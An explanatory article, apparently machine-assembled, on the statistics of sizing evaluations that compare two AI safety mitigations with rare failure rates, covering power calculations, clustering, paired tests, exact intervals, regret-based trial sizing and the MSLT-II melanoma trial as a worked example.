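# Sample sizes for comparing two AI safety mitigations when failures are rare

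## Choosing between two mitigations that both seldom fail

A mitigation is a measure that developers use to make an AI system fail less often, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that screens answers before a user sees them, or a second model that monitors the first. The developer decides what counts as a failure, which may be a harmful answer, a leaked password or an act of deception during a task. To find out how often a mitigation lets failures through, the developer gives the system a set of evaluation tasks and scores each attempt, or run, as a failure or not. All the runs under one mitigation make up an arm, a term from clinical trials.

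Suppose the developer has two candidate mitigations, A and B, and can adopt only one, perhaps because they are two ways of training the same model. Each has a true failure rate, p_A or p_B, that nobody can observe directly. The developer makes n runs under each, counts the failures, and adopts A or B for all later uses. Runs take time and money, so the developer wants a small n. But the system may be used an enormous number of times, and then even tiny failure rates matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, and so produces about one harmful output a day. Similarly, if p_A and p_B differ by a tenth of a percentage point, the worse mitigation leads to 1,000 more failures per million uses.

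### The noise in a small count

If A fails 3 times and B fails 6 times in an evaluation of 1,000 runs per arm, the result is only weak evidence that A halves the failure rate. If both mitigations had the same true failure rate of 0.45%, their counts would still differ by three or more in about 40% of evaluations of this size.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the number of failures in n runs follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the variance nearly equals the mean. The count then almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is λ = np. The probability of k failures is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, and the standard deviation is √λ. A mitigation with a true failure rate of 0.3% will therefore fail 3 times in 1,000 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Counts of 1 or 5 would not be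 unusual, and about one evaluation in twenty would record no failures.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error, √λ/λ = 1/√λ. The developer does not know λ, so they substitute the observed number of failures. The relative error of the estimated rate is about 58% with 3 failures, 41% with 6, and 10% with 100. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of failures observed and hardly at all on the number of runs it took to find them. To estimate a rate of 0.3% to within a tenth of its value (one standard deviation), the developer needs about 100 failures, which takes about 33,000 runs. A rate of 0.03% would take about 330,000 runs.

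For a given number of runs, the absolute error in an estimated failure rate is much smaller when failures are rare. The standard error is about √(p/n) for small p, or 0.17 percentage points for a rate of 0.3% and 1,000 runs. With the same number of runs, a failure rate of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. A developer needs relative precision to claim that A halves the failure rate, but absolute precision is enough to avoid adopting a much worse mitigation, and it takes far fewer runs when failures are rare.

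*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference between two independent arms as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(0.17² + 0.24²), or about 0.3 points. The observed gap of 0.3 points is therefore about one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.9. If both arms use the same tasks, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each task, which narrows the interval when the two systems tend to fail on the same tasks.

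The usual intervals, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. The bell curve fits badly when there are few failures. For A's 3 failures the interval starts at −0.04%, an impossible rate, and for an arm with no failures it has zero width. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which such intervals, on small evaluations, do not contain the true value with the stated frequency. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, a formula that stays within the possible range. The Wilson interval is 0.10% to 0.88% for A and 0.28% to 1.30% for B. The paper's full title limits its warning to fewer than a few hundred datapoints, but with failures this rare the problem persists at 1,000, because the approximation needs enough failures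 as well as enough runs.

All these formulas also assume that runs are independent, which is seldom true in real evaluations. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of a security company, that developers of test suites write many prompts from few templates, and that prompts from one template tend to fail together. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs carry about as much information as 526 independent ones.

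Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which records failures on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Treating each prompt as one run gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

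### When an arm has no failures

A mitigation that never failed in n runs may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% confidence upper bound, the largest rate that would still produce no failures one time in twenty. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, Kaur puts the exact bound at 0.57%, or one in 174.

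How reassuring a clean result is depends on which failure rates the developer worries about. By Kaur's figures, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 59.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so nearly always.

Doctors have long faced the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does no harm. It also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. This matters for AI evaluations too. If the scorer misses half of all failures, 1,000 runs with no detected failures bound the rate of detected failures at 0.3% but the real rate at only 0.6%.

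Now suppose A and B both come through 1,000 runs without a failure. The evaluation gives no ground for preferring either. But if both rates lie below 0.3%, the gap between them must also lie below 0.3 points, so a wrong choice cannot cost more than that. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, both together with about 90%.)

### Safe enough, effective, or better

Developers use evaluations of this kind to answer at least three different questions, and a sample that is the right size for one question can be far too small, or much larger than necessary, for another.

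To decide whether a mitigation is safe enough, a developer compares its failure rate with a threshold and needs no data on the other mitigation. If the developer will accept a failure rate of up to 1%, the rule of three requires about 300 runs with no failures, or about 3,000 if the threshold is 0.1%.

To learn whether a mitigation works at all, the developer compares the system with and without it. This takes few runs unless the system already fails rarely without the mitigation. If the system fails in 20% of runs without the mitigation and 0.3% with it, a hundred runs of each will show around 20 failures without it and none or one with it, a difference that is obvious without a statistical test.

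It is hard to tell which of two working mitigations is better, because both failure counts are small and the difference between them is even smaller. Kaur distinguishes bounding one model's harm rate from detecting a difference between two models, and notes that a benchmark can be adequate for the first but underpowered for the second. An evaluation can therefore demonstrate that mitigations A and B are both safe enough while providing little evidence about which is safer.

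Proving that A and B differ is a separate aim from choosing one of them. A scientist may suspend judgment when the data can't prove a difference, but a developer still has to ship something. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalysed a completed medical trial with ever smaller samples. As the sample shrank, the trial was more and more likely to miss statistical significance, yet the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. This was a single trial, and an easy one because the treatment both saved money and improved health. It does show that, in real data, a sample can be too small to reliably prove a difference and still support a choice.

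### Wrong choices and their cost

The conventional way to plan a comparison starts from a significance test. One mitigation, usually the one already in use, is kept unless the data would be surprising if the new one were no better. A Type I error is adopting the new mitigation when it is no better, and a Type II error is missing a real improvement. Power is the probability that the test detects an improvement of a stated size, called the target difference, if it exists, so it equals one minus the probability of a Type II error at that size. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, quote the international guidance for drug trials: a Type I error rate of 5% or less and a Type II error rate of 10% to 20%, which means power of 80% to 90%. These error rates and the target difference determine the sample size, through formulas covered with the red-team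 test suites below.

With 3 failures for A and 6 for B, the gap is one standard error, well short of the 1.64 needed for such a test to favour A at the one-sided 5% level. A developer already using B would therefore keep it, even though it failed twice as often, while the same data would lead a developer already using A to keep A. There is sometimes a good reason to favour the mitigation in use, such as the cost of switching or a long record of safe operation. But if both candidates are new, somebody has to designate one as the incumbent just to run the test.

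The simplest alternative, the empirical success rule, is to adopt whichever mitigation failed less often in the evaluation and, on a tie, to split the uses evenly or toss a coin. The rule treats A and B alike and always yields a choice, but the choice can be wrong. If the true failure rates are 0.3% for A and 0.6% for B, and each is run 1,000 times, B shows fewer failures than A in about 12% of evaluations and the two tie in about 8%. With a coin toss for the ties, the rule picks the worse mitigation in roughly 16% of evaluations.

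Is 16% too much? That depends on what the mistake costs, and neither error rates nor power contain that information. Regret does. For given true rates, the regret of a way of choosing is how far its choices fall short of the better option, averaged over imagined repetitions of the evaluation. With two options, as Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, shows, it is a simple product:

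regret = (probability of choosing the worse mitigation) × |p_A − p_B|

If B fails half a percentage point more often than A and the developer has a 20% chance of choosing B, regret is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points. This is the average of an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing the full half point, or 5,000 extra failures in a million uses. For the failure rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, the 16% chance of choosing the worse mitigation makes regret about 0.05 points.

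Manski uses an invented cancer treatment to show how far error rates and regret can diverge. Patients on the existing treatment live one year on average. A new treatment will give them either a third of a year or five years, but nobody knows which. A trial with the conventional Type I error rate of 5% and Type II error rate of 20% decides between the treatments. If the new treatment is worse, regret is 5% of two-thirds of a year, or 1/30 of a year. If it is better, regret is 20% of four years, or 4/5 of a year. The convention therefore sets the stricter limit on the mistake that harms patients less. Manski chose the numbers to make the convention look bad, but a trial planner following the convention could have used the same error rates in this case.

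Under the empirical success rule, regret is small when A and B are nearly equal, because the developer will often choose wrongly but lose almost nothing. Regret is also small when they are far apart, because a mistake would matter a lot but the counts will almost always favor the better mitigation. Regret is largest at intermediate gaps, which are wide enough to matter but narrow enough that noise can reverse the observed order. Since the developer does not know the true rates, one cautious approach is to choose n so that the largest regret over all the rates held possible stays within a tolerable limit, which is how Manski and Tetenov would size a clinical trial.

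## Eight red-team test suites: the sample that statistical power demands

A red-team test suite is a fixed set of prompts for checking how a model handles dangerous or sensitive requests. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur audits eight widely used suites and finds that none has enough prompts to distinguish a model that does harm on 1% of prompts from one that does harm on 0.5% with the usual 80% power. Kaur puts the requirement at about 3,679 prompts per arm for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 4,670 for a two-sided test, but the largest suite has only 2,100.

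Kaur calculated these figures from assumed harm rates, without running any models. The rates are the same for every suite, and only the number of prompts varies. The audit therefore measures the suites' size and provides little information about their quality, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Where the 3,679 comes from

Suppose a developer uses mitigation B, which fails in 1% of runs, and is considering A, which fails in 0.5%. The developer makes n runs under each and subtracts A's observed failure rate from B's. The result will scatter around the true difference, δ = 0.5 percentage points. A single run has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of the observed difference is V/n, where

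V = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 0.004975 + 0.0099 = 0.014875

and the standard error is √(V/n).

The developer adopts A if the observed difference exceeds some cut-off. If A were no better than B, the difference would scatter around zero, and it should exceed the cut-off in at most 5% of evaluations. On a bell curve this puts the cut-off 1.645 standard errors above zero. If A does halve the failure rate, the difference scatters around δ and should exceed the cut-off in 80% of evaluations, which puts the cut-off 0.842 standard errors below δ. Both conditions hold when δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(V/n). Solving for n, and writing z_α and z_β for the two multipliers, gives

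n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here (z_α + z_β)² is 6.183 and V/δ² is 595, so n is 3,679. A two-sided test also tests whether A is worse, so it splits the 5% significance level between the two directions. This raises z_α from 1.645 to 1.960 and n to 4,670. In the one-sided design, the developer can expect about 37 failures from B and 18 from A, and will adopt A if B's failures exceed A's by more than about 12.

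The same formula gives the power of a suite of fixed size. Kaur instead simulated 8,000 evaluations for each setting, and the two methods agree fairly well.

| Suite | Prompts | What it measures | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusal of harmless requests | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.7% | 20% |
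| AdvBench | 520 | Compliance with harmful requests | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Multiple-choice knowledge about safety | 59.3% | 59% |

Two of these four suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, do not measure harmful behavior. XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts, and a model scores badly by refusing them. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, and the 2,100 questions are a Chinese subset from which its creators removed items with highly sensitive keywords. SafetyBench has the most power, but it could not detect a change in harmful behavior however many questions it had. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the common scale, arguing that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment. AdvBench and HarmBench do test for harm, and each would detect a halving of the failure rate about one time in five.

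The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed 1% rate. To detect a fall from 8% to 4%, the formula requires only 433 runs per arm, and Kaur finds that half of the suites are that large. Kaur calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative", since developers have published few estimates for frontier models.

### Why rarer failures need larger samples

Suppose A cuts B's failure rate p by a fraction f, so that δ = fp. When failures are rare, V is close to the sum of the two rates, (2 − f)p. The formula then becomes

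n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (2 − f) / (f² p)

With f fixed, the sample grows as 1/p. For a halving, n is about 37/p one-sided and 47/p two-sided.

| Failure rate, B to A | Runs per arm, one-sided | Runs per arm, two-sided | Expected failures, B and A (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 340 | 432 | 34 and 17 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 | 37 and 18 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 37,060 | 47,050 | 37 and 19 |
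| 0.01% to 0.005% | 370,900 | 470,900 | 37 and 19 |

The last column hardly changes. The developer needs around 55 failures in all to detect a halving, and n is the number of runs it takes to collect them. The evaluation of 1,000 runs per arm described earlier had only 9 failures, 3 for A and 6 for B. If the true rates were 0.3% and 0.6%, its power was about 26%, and the formula would have required 6,150 runs per arm.

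The required sample grows as failures become rarer because the relative reduction is held fixed. If the absolute difference is held fixed instead, rarer failures require fewer runs. Detecting a gap of half a percentage point takes about 43,500 runs per arm if B fails in 10% of runs, but 3,679 if B fails in 1%.

### Choosing the target difference

Kaur uses a 50% reduction as the target because, according to the preprint, safety reports claim this improvement most often. A smaller target would have produced a very different audit. With a 1% baseline failure rate, the one-sided test needs 1,362 runs per arm to detect a fall to 0.25%, 3,679 for a fall to 0.5%, 17,157 for a fall to 0.75%, and about 116,000 for a fall to 0.9%. The sample size formula divides by the square of the target difference, which planners can choose more freely than any other input.

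In principle, the target should be the smallest improvement that would change the decision, or one that earlier data make plausible. Developers who have neither often use a conventional value. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares models with and without an added safety layer, and scores whether each conversation is escalated properly. Because there were no pilot data, the study set a target of 0.20 for Cohen's h, which is the difference between the two rates after each rate p is converted to 2 arcsin √p. With 80% power and a two-sided test, this gave a sample size of 197 risk-containing conversations per model.

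A fall from 50% to 40% is a change of about 0.20 on this scale. From a starting rate of 1%, a change of 0.20 means a fall to practically zero, and from 0.5%, even eliminating every failure would be a smaller change than that. A convention that is reasonable for common outcomes therefore makes an evaluation of rare failures look large enough when it could detect almost no differences.

Targets in percentage points have a similar problem. Miller concludes from a worked example with a 3-point target that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether a cheaper way of running models makes them less safe, treats two configurations as equivalent if their rates differ by less than 3 points. Two mitigations that both fail in under 3% of runs always meet that standard, even if one fails ten times as often as the other.

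Some evaluators start with the sample they have and calculate what difference it can detect. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, reports that about 252 runs per model and condition could detect differences of 10 to 13 points with 80% power. Reporting this is useful because it shows readers that the design would miss any difference between two mitigations that both seldom fail. The calculation becomes misleading if developers choose a target difference to fit the sample size they can manage, then present it as the difference that matters. Manski and Tetenov's approach, which sizes samples by regret, needs no target difference.

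### What counts as one run

The formula gives the number of independent runs needed. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so sampling five responses to each gives 2,600 scored responses. These provide less information than 2,600 independent runs, because a prompt that defeats a mitigation once is likely to defeat it again.

The correction for clusters given earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, shows how many fewer. It comes from adding up variances. If one run has variance σ², the total for a cluster of m runs has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

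mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would have given a variance of mσ². To get the same precision, the developer must therefore multiply the sample by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 2,600 responses carry as much information as 867 independent runs.

Sampling more responses per prompt would not help much, because the effective sample approaches a limit of the number of prompts divided by ρ, here 1,040. AdvBench could reach 3,679 effective runs only if ρ were below 0.14. Miller reaches the same conclusion by splitting the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Only the second part shrinks with resampling. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut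 the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four open models 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, 20 times each, with varying random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once, and some of those changes were errors by the judge. Larsen reasonably concludes that one response is too few to classify a prompt reliably. But at least 72% of prompts got the same label all 20 times, so for most prompts the extra responses added nothing. To compare overall failure rates, it is usually better to spend the budget on new prompts than on more responses to old ones. Repeated sampling is more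 useful when failures are rare for each prompt. Angell and colleagues found queries that produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples, which supports using importance sampling, a method that makes rare outputs artificially common and then corrects for it.

The Claude 2 model card reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each prompt, but the unit of failure is unclear, which greatly affects the sample size a developer would plan for. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. To detect a halving of that rate, a developer would need about 15,000 independent runs per arm at 0.24% and 3,000 at 1.2%. The card adds that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which Kaur reads as correlation within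 a cluster "described in words". Across nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and attempts, and none with the information on dependence needed to interpret it.

Prompts from one template form clusters too. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which would raise the required sample from 3,679 to about 12,500. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated correlations of about 0.74 between math problems generated from one template and about 0.04 between programming tasks from one software repository. For clusters of ten, these give design effects of 7.7 and 1.4, so the developer would need about 28,000 runs per arm with the higher correlation and 5,000 with the lower. Miller, using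 Anthropic models, found that standard errors on a reading test with many questions per passage tripled once the calculation allowed for clustering, which is equivalent to cutting the sample to a ninth.

None of these measurements comes from rare failures, where the correlation may be quite different. Qiu shows that developers can often estimate the correlation in advance from earlier results. On the programming tasks, the results of ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much concentrating the tasks in a few repositories would widen the spread of scores for a typical new system. The prediction was less accurate when all the tasks were in one repository. Such an estimate would be harder for a mitigation that has only ever failed six times, because six failures give little evidence of whether failures cluster.

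A cruder check is to keep one run from each cluster and discard the rest. *Mind the GAP* did this with three runs per configuration, and 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant; the three smallest did not. When failures are rare, this check would waste scarce data, because it also discards about two-thirds of the failures.

The problem is most extreme with human testers. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each one to the last response, has carried out one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no information shared with the first.

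### Giving both arms the same prompts

So far the two arms have been independent of each other. If the developer gives both mitigations the same prompts, an unusually hard set of prompts raises both failure counts, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The variance falls by twice the covariance between the two scores. Miller calls this a "free" reduction. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance in half. (Miller's paper prints a third for this case, but the variances and covariance it starts from give a half.)

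When each run is scored only as a failure or not, McNemar's test compares A and B using only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which exactly one mitigation failed. Prompts on which both failed or neither failed don't help show which is better. If A and B have the same failure rate, the failure in each discordant pair is equally likely to be A's or B's, so the developer can calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

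Let c be the proportion of prompts on which both fail. For rare failures, pairing reduces V from about p_A + p_B to about p_A + p_B − 2c, so the saving depends entirely on how often the failures coincide. Take the rates of 1% and 0.5% again:

- If B fails on every prompt on which A fails, the required number of prompts drops from 3,679 to about 1,230.
- If half of A's failures coincide with one of B's, it is about 2,470.
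- If a tenth of them coincide, it is about 3,460.
- If the failures are independent, it is still 3,679.

Pairing can save few runs even when two mitigations have exactly the same weak spots. Suppose 10% of prompts are dangerous, and each of these causes a failure 10% of the time under B and 5% of the time under A. The overall failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, as before. But B also fails on only a tenth of the prompts that A fails on, so pairing saves just 6% of the runs. Pairing works much better if dangerous prompts cause failures nearly every time. It also requires both mitigations to be vulnerable to the same prompts, which is doubtful if, say, one is a filter and the other a form of training.

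*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares safety-trained models with less restricted versions on 30 security tasks, using five random seeds, which gives 150 pairs of runs per comparison. The rare events here were successes, but the statistics are the same. In one comparison, the less restricted model succeeded 21 times and the safety-trained model once, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.000011. That value implies 22 discordant pairs, in which only one model succeeded, so the two models never succeeded in the same pair. In another comparison, with 3 successes against 8, the reported p-value of 0.18 implies that both models succeeded in exactly one pair. Pairing therefore removed 2 of the 11 successes from the noise in the second comparison and none in the first.

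Testing both mitigations on the same prompts is still sensible, because it takes no extra work and prevents one from getting harder prompts by chance. But a developer should not count on pairing to reduce the sample size without evidence that both mitigations tend to fail on the same prompts.

### Tests and intervals for a handful of failures

The power formula uses a normal approximation, which is tolerable with 37 and 18 expected failures. Evaluations smaller than the required sample have far fewer. With 250 runs per arm, the size of XSTest, a developer would expect 2.5 failures at a 1% failure rate and 1.25 at 0.5%.

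Suppose B has 3 failures and A has none. The usual test, based on the bell curve, gives a one-sided p-value of 4%, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the two mitigations were equally good, each failure would be equally likely to occur under either one, and all three would occur under B with probability 1/8, or 12.5%. Fisher's exact test uses this reasoning, so when A has no failures, B needs at least 5 for the difference to be significant at the same level. Nearly all of the 14.9% power in the table for XSTest comes from evaluations with no failures for A and three or more for B. With Fisher's test, the power drops to about 4%.

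The usual test's overall false alarm rate in this example is still about 5%, because results like 3 to 0 are uncommon when both mitigations fail in 1% of runs. Fisher's test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% whatever the true failure rates are, but it misses more real differences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider it too conservative for that reason in their position paper against relying on the central limit theorem in small evaluations.

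Confidence intervals based on the bell curve do worse. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, so most were far from the edges, where the approximation is worst. For a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 runs, an exact calculation shows that the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, because it misses whenever there are no failures or just one. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 97% of the time in the same case. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, doesn't solve the problem, because every resample of an arm with no failures also has no failures.

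To compare two independent arms, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that takes a few lines of code. It initially assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After k failures in n runs, the probabilities for the true rate follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The developer draws a few thousand values from each arm's distribution and subtracts A's from B's. If A fails 3 times and B fails 6 times in 1,000 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +1.0 percentage points, and the probability that A has the lower failure rate is about 83%. When failures are this rare, the initial assumption has some influence because it acts like one extra failure in each arm. The average estimate for A is therefore 0.4%, although only 0.3% of its runs failed.

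For paired runs, the exact version of McNemar's test replaces Fisher's test. *SafeStart* combines it with Tango intervals, which are designed for differences between paired proportions. Clustered runs are harder to analyze. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered evaluations, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

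The required sample size also depends on the test. A standard correction for Fisher's test adds roughly 2/δ runs to each arm, where δ is the difference between the two failure rates. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% then takes about 4,070 runs per arm instead of 3,679. For a halving of the failure rate, the increase stays at around 11% however rare failures are, because the expected number of failures stays the same.

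## The MSLT-II melanoma trial: sizing by a tolerable shortfall

When a melanoma has spread to a nearby lymph node, surgeons can remove the remaining nodes in the area (completion dissection) or leave them in place and watch them by ultrasound. MSLT-II, the second Multicenter Selective Lymphadenectomy Trial, compared these two options. Its investigators used a power calculation to set a target of 1,925 patients, and 63 centers enrolled 1,939 between 2004 and 2014. In *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, Manski and Tetenov (2019) calculate that 488 patients, 244 per arm, would have been enough to choose between dissection and observation.

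Faries, Thompson and colleagues (2017) report in *Completion Dissection or Observation for Sentinel-Node Metastasis in Melanoma* that the planned sample gave 83% power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in the share of patients who had not died of melanoma, using a two-sided test. With 488 patients, the same test would have had only about 31% power. Without disputing these figures, Manski and Tetenov claim that doctors who simply adopted the treatment with the better average result in such a trial would do nearly as well, on average, as doctors who knew which treatment was better.

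Three-year survival was 86% in both arms. But lymphedema, a chronic swelling that can follow the removal of lymph nodes, affected 24.1% of patients in the dissection arm and 6.3% in the observation arm.

### Putting survival and lymphedema on one scale

The power calculation considered survival alone, but a patient choosing between the two treatments would also care about lymphedema. Manski and Tetenov therefore score each patient's welfare as 1 for surviving three years and 0 for dying sooner, and subtract a fraction h if dissection leads to lymphedema. They set h at 0.2, based on a study that asked patients how much the condition reduced their quality of life. A survivor with lymphedema scores 0.8. They treat the side effects of observation as negligible, so the averages to compare are

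observation: survival rate
dissection: survival rate − 0.2 × lymphedema rate

At the 24.1% rate seen in the trial, lymphedema costs 4.8 points of welfare. Dissection would have to raise survival by 4.8 points just to break even, and the trial's target difference was 5 points. On this scale, the improvement that the investigators designed MSLT-II to detect would hardly have justified the operation. (Subtracting the lymphedema seen under observation as well lowers the break-even point to 3.6 points.)

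The scale is crude. It subtracts the same 0.2 for every case of lymphedema, although Faries and colleagues classed 64% of cases as mild and only 3% as severe. It also leaves out recurrence in the lymph nodes, which dissection reduced. After three years, 92% of the dissection arm had no recurrence there, compared with 77% of the observation arm. Manski and Tetenov acknowledge that patients may have more complex preferences. Their method works with any welfare function, but the planner has to choose one before calculating a sample size.

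### From regret to a sample size

Manski and Tetenov set out the general method in a 2015 working paper and published it as *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (2016). Regret is the loss from a wrong choice times the probability of making that choice. It depends on the true rates, which the planner does not know, so the planner first lists every combination of true rates that seems possible (the state space). For a given sample size, the planner calculates regret for each combination and takes the largest value, the maximum regret. The planner then finds the smallest sample that keeps maximum regret at or below ε, the average shortfall they will tolerate.

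The smallest possible evaluation runs each mitigation once. Suppose mitigation A's failure rate is lower than B's by δ, and the developer adopts whichever mitigation did not fail, tossing a coin on a tie. The probability that only B fails exceeds the probability that only A fails by δ, so the developer adopts B with probability (1 − δ)/2. Regret is δ times that probability, or δ(1 − δ)/2. It is largest, at 12.5 points, when δ is 50 points. Tossing a coin without any data has a regret of δ/2, which can reach 50 points.

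If ε were 15 points, one run per arm would be enough, which matches Manski and Tetenov's table of exact results. In the table, the required sample is 6 runs per arm for an ε of 5 points, 17 for 3 points and 145 for 1 point. These sample sizes are sufficient for any true rates from 0 to 100%. Ruling out part of that range may reduce the required sample and cannot increase it.

Guarding against the worst case is a cautious way to plan, and the lopinavir–ritonavir trial below takes up whether it is a reasonable one.

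### A formula for the normal approximation

For all but very small samples, a bell curve gives maximum regret without a search. As in the power calculation, the observed difference scatters around the true difference δ with standard error s = √(V/n), where V is the sum of the variances of a single outcome in each arm. The empirical success rule picks the worse option when the observed difference has the wrong sign. The probability of that is Φ(−δ/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Writing t for δ/s, the gap measured in standard errors, gives

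regret = δ × Φ(−δ/s) = s × t × Φ(−t)

The table shows how this rises and falls with the gap. Its last two columns are for a one-sided 5% test when the new option is better.

| True gap, in standard errors | Wrong choice, empirical success | Regret, empirical success | Wrong choice, 5% test | Regret, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.100s | 92% | 0.230s |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.170s | 81% | 0.611s |
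| 1.5 | 7% | 0.100s | 56% | 0.836s |
| 2 | 2% | 0.046s | 36% | 0.723s |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004s | 9% | 0.263s |

Under the empirical success rule, regret peaks at about 0.170s, when the gap is three-quarters of a standard error and the developer chooses wrongly 23% of the time. Setting 0.170 × √(V/n) equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = V × (0.170/ε)²

V also depends on the true rates, so the planner uses its largest value in the state space, which is 0.61 for MSLT-II. With ε = 0.0085, the formula gives 0.61 × 400, or 244 patients per arm. Manski and Tetenov obtained the same number by computing regret exactly and searching for its maximum numerically. They found that the two methods agree closely above 100 patients per arm, but that the normal approximation understates maximum regret in very small samples.

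A V of 0.61 requires a medically unlikely pattern in which about half the patients die within three years and, among those who have the operation, lymphedema affects everyone who dies and nobody who survives. At the survival and lymphedema rates that the trial found, and with lymphedema unrelated to survival, V would be about 0.25 and the formula would give about 100 patients per arm. Manski and Tetenov chose not to assume any such knowledge in advance. When failures are rare, a believable upper limit on the failure rates reduces the required sample much further, as the worked design in the next section shows.

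### Why a significance test needs about 24 times the sample

A one-sided 5% test adopts the new option only if it leads by more than 1.645 standard errors. If the new option really is better by δ, the test misses it with probability Φ(1.645 − δ/s), so regret is s × t × Φ(1.645 − t). This peaks at about 0.837s, when the gap is 1.46 standard errors. There the test keeps the inferior option 57% of the time. To bring maximum regret down to ε, the planner needs

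n = V × (0.837/ε)²

which is (0.837/0.170)², or about 24 times, the sample that the empirical success rule needs.

When outcomes are scored only as success or failure, V is at most 0.5. For an ε of one percentage point, the two formulas then give 145 per arm for the empirical success rule and about 3,500 for the 5% test. Manski and Tetenov's exact figures are 145 and 3,488, and they find 7,963 for a test at the 1% level. In *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, Tetenov (2017) rounds the 5% test's maximum regret to five times that of the empirical success rule, which means the test needs 25 times the sample to match it.

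The test does so badly by this measure because it protects almost exclusively against one mistake, adopting a worse option. When the new option is worse, the test's regret never exceeds about 0.008s, roughly a hundredth of its maximum when the new option is better. The empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.170s in both cases. Maximum regret counts only the larger of the two figures, so the test's low regret in the first case does not improve its score. A planner who considers wrongly adopting the new option much more serious than missing an improvement should not weigh the two mistakes equally. Drug regulators may have reasons to take this view, which a later section covers.

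### Graded outcomes and more than two options

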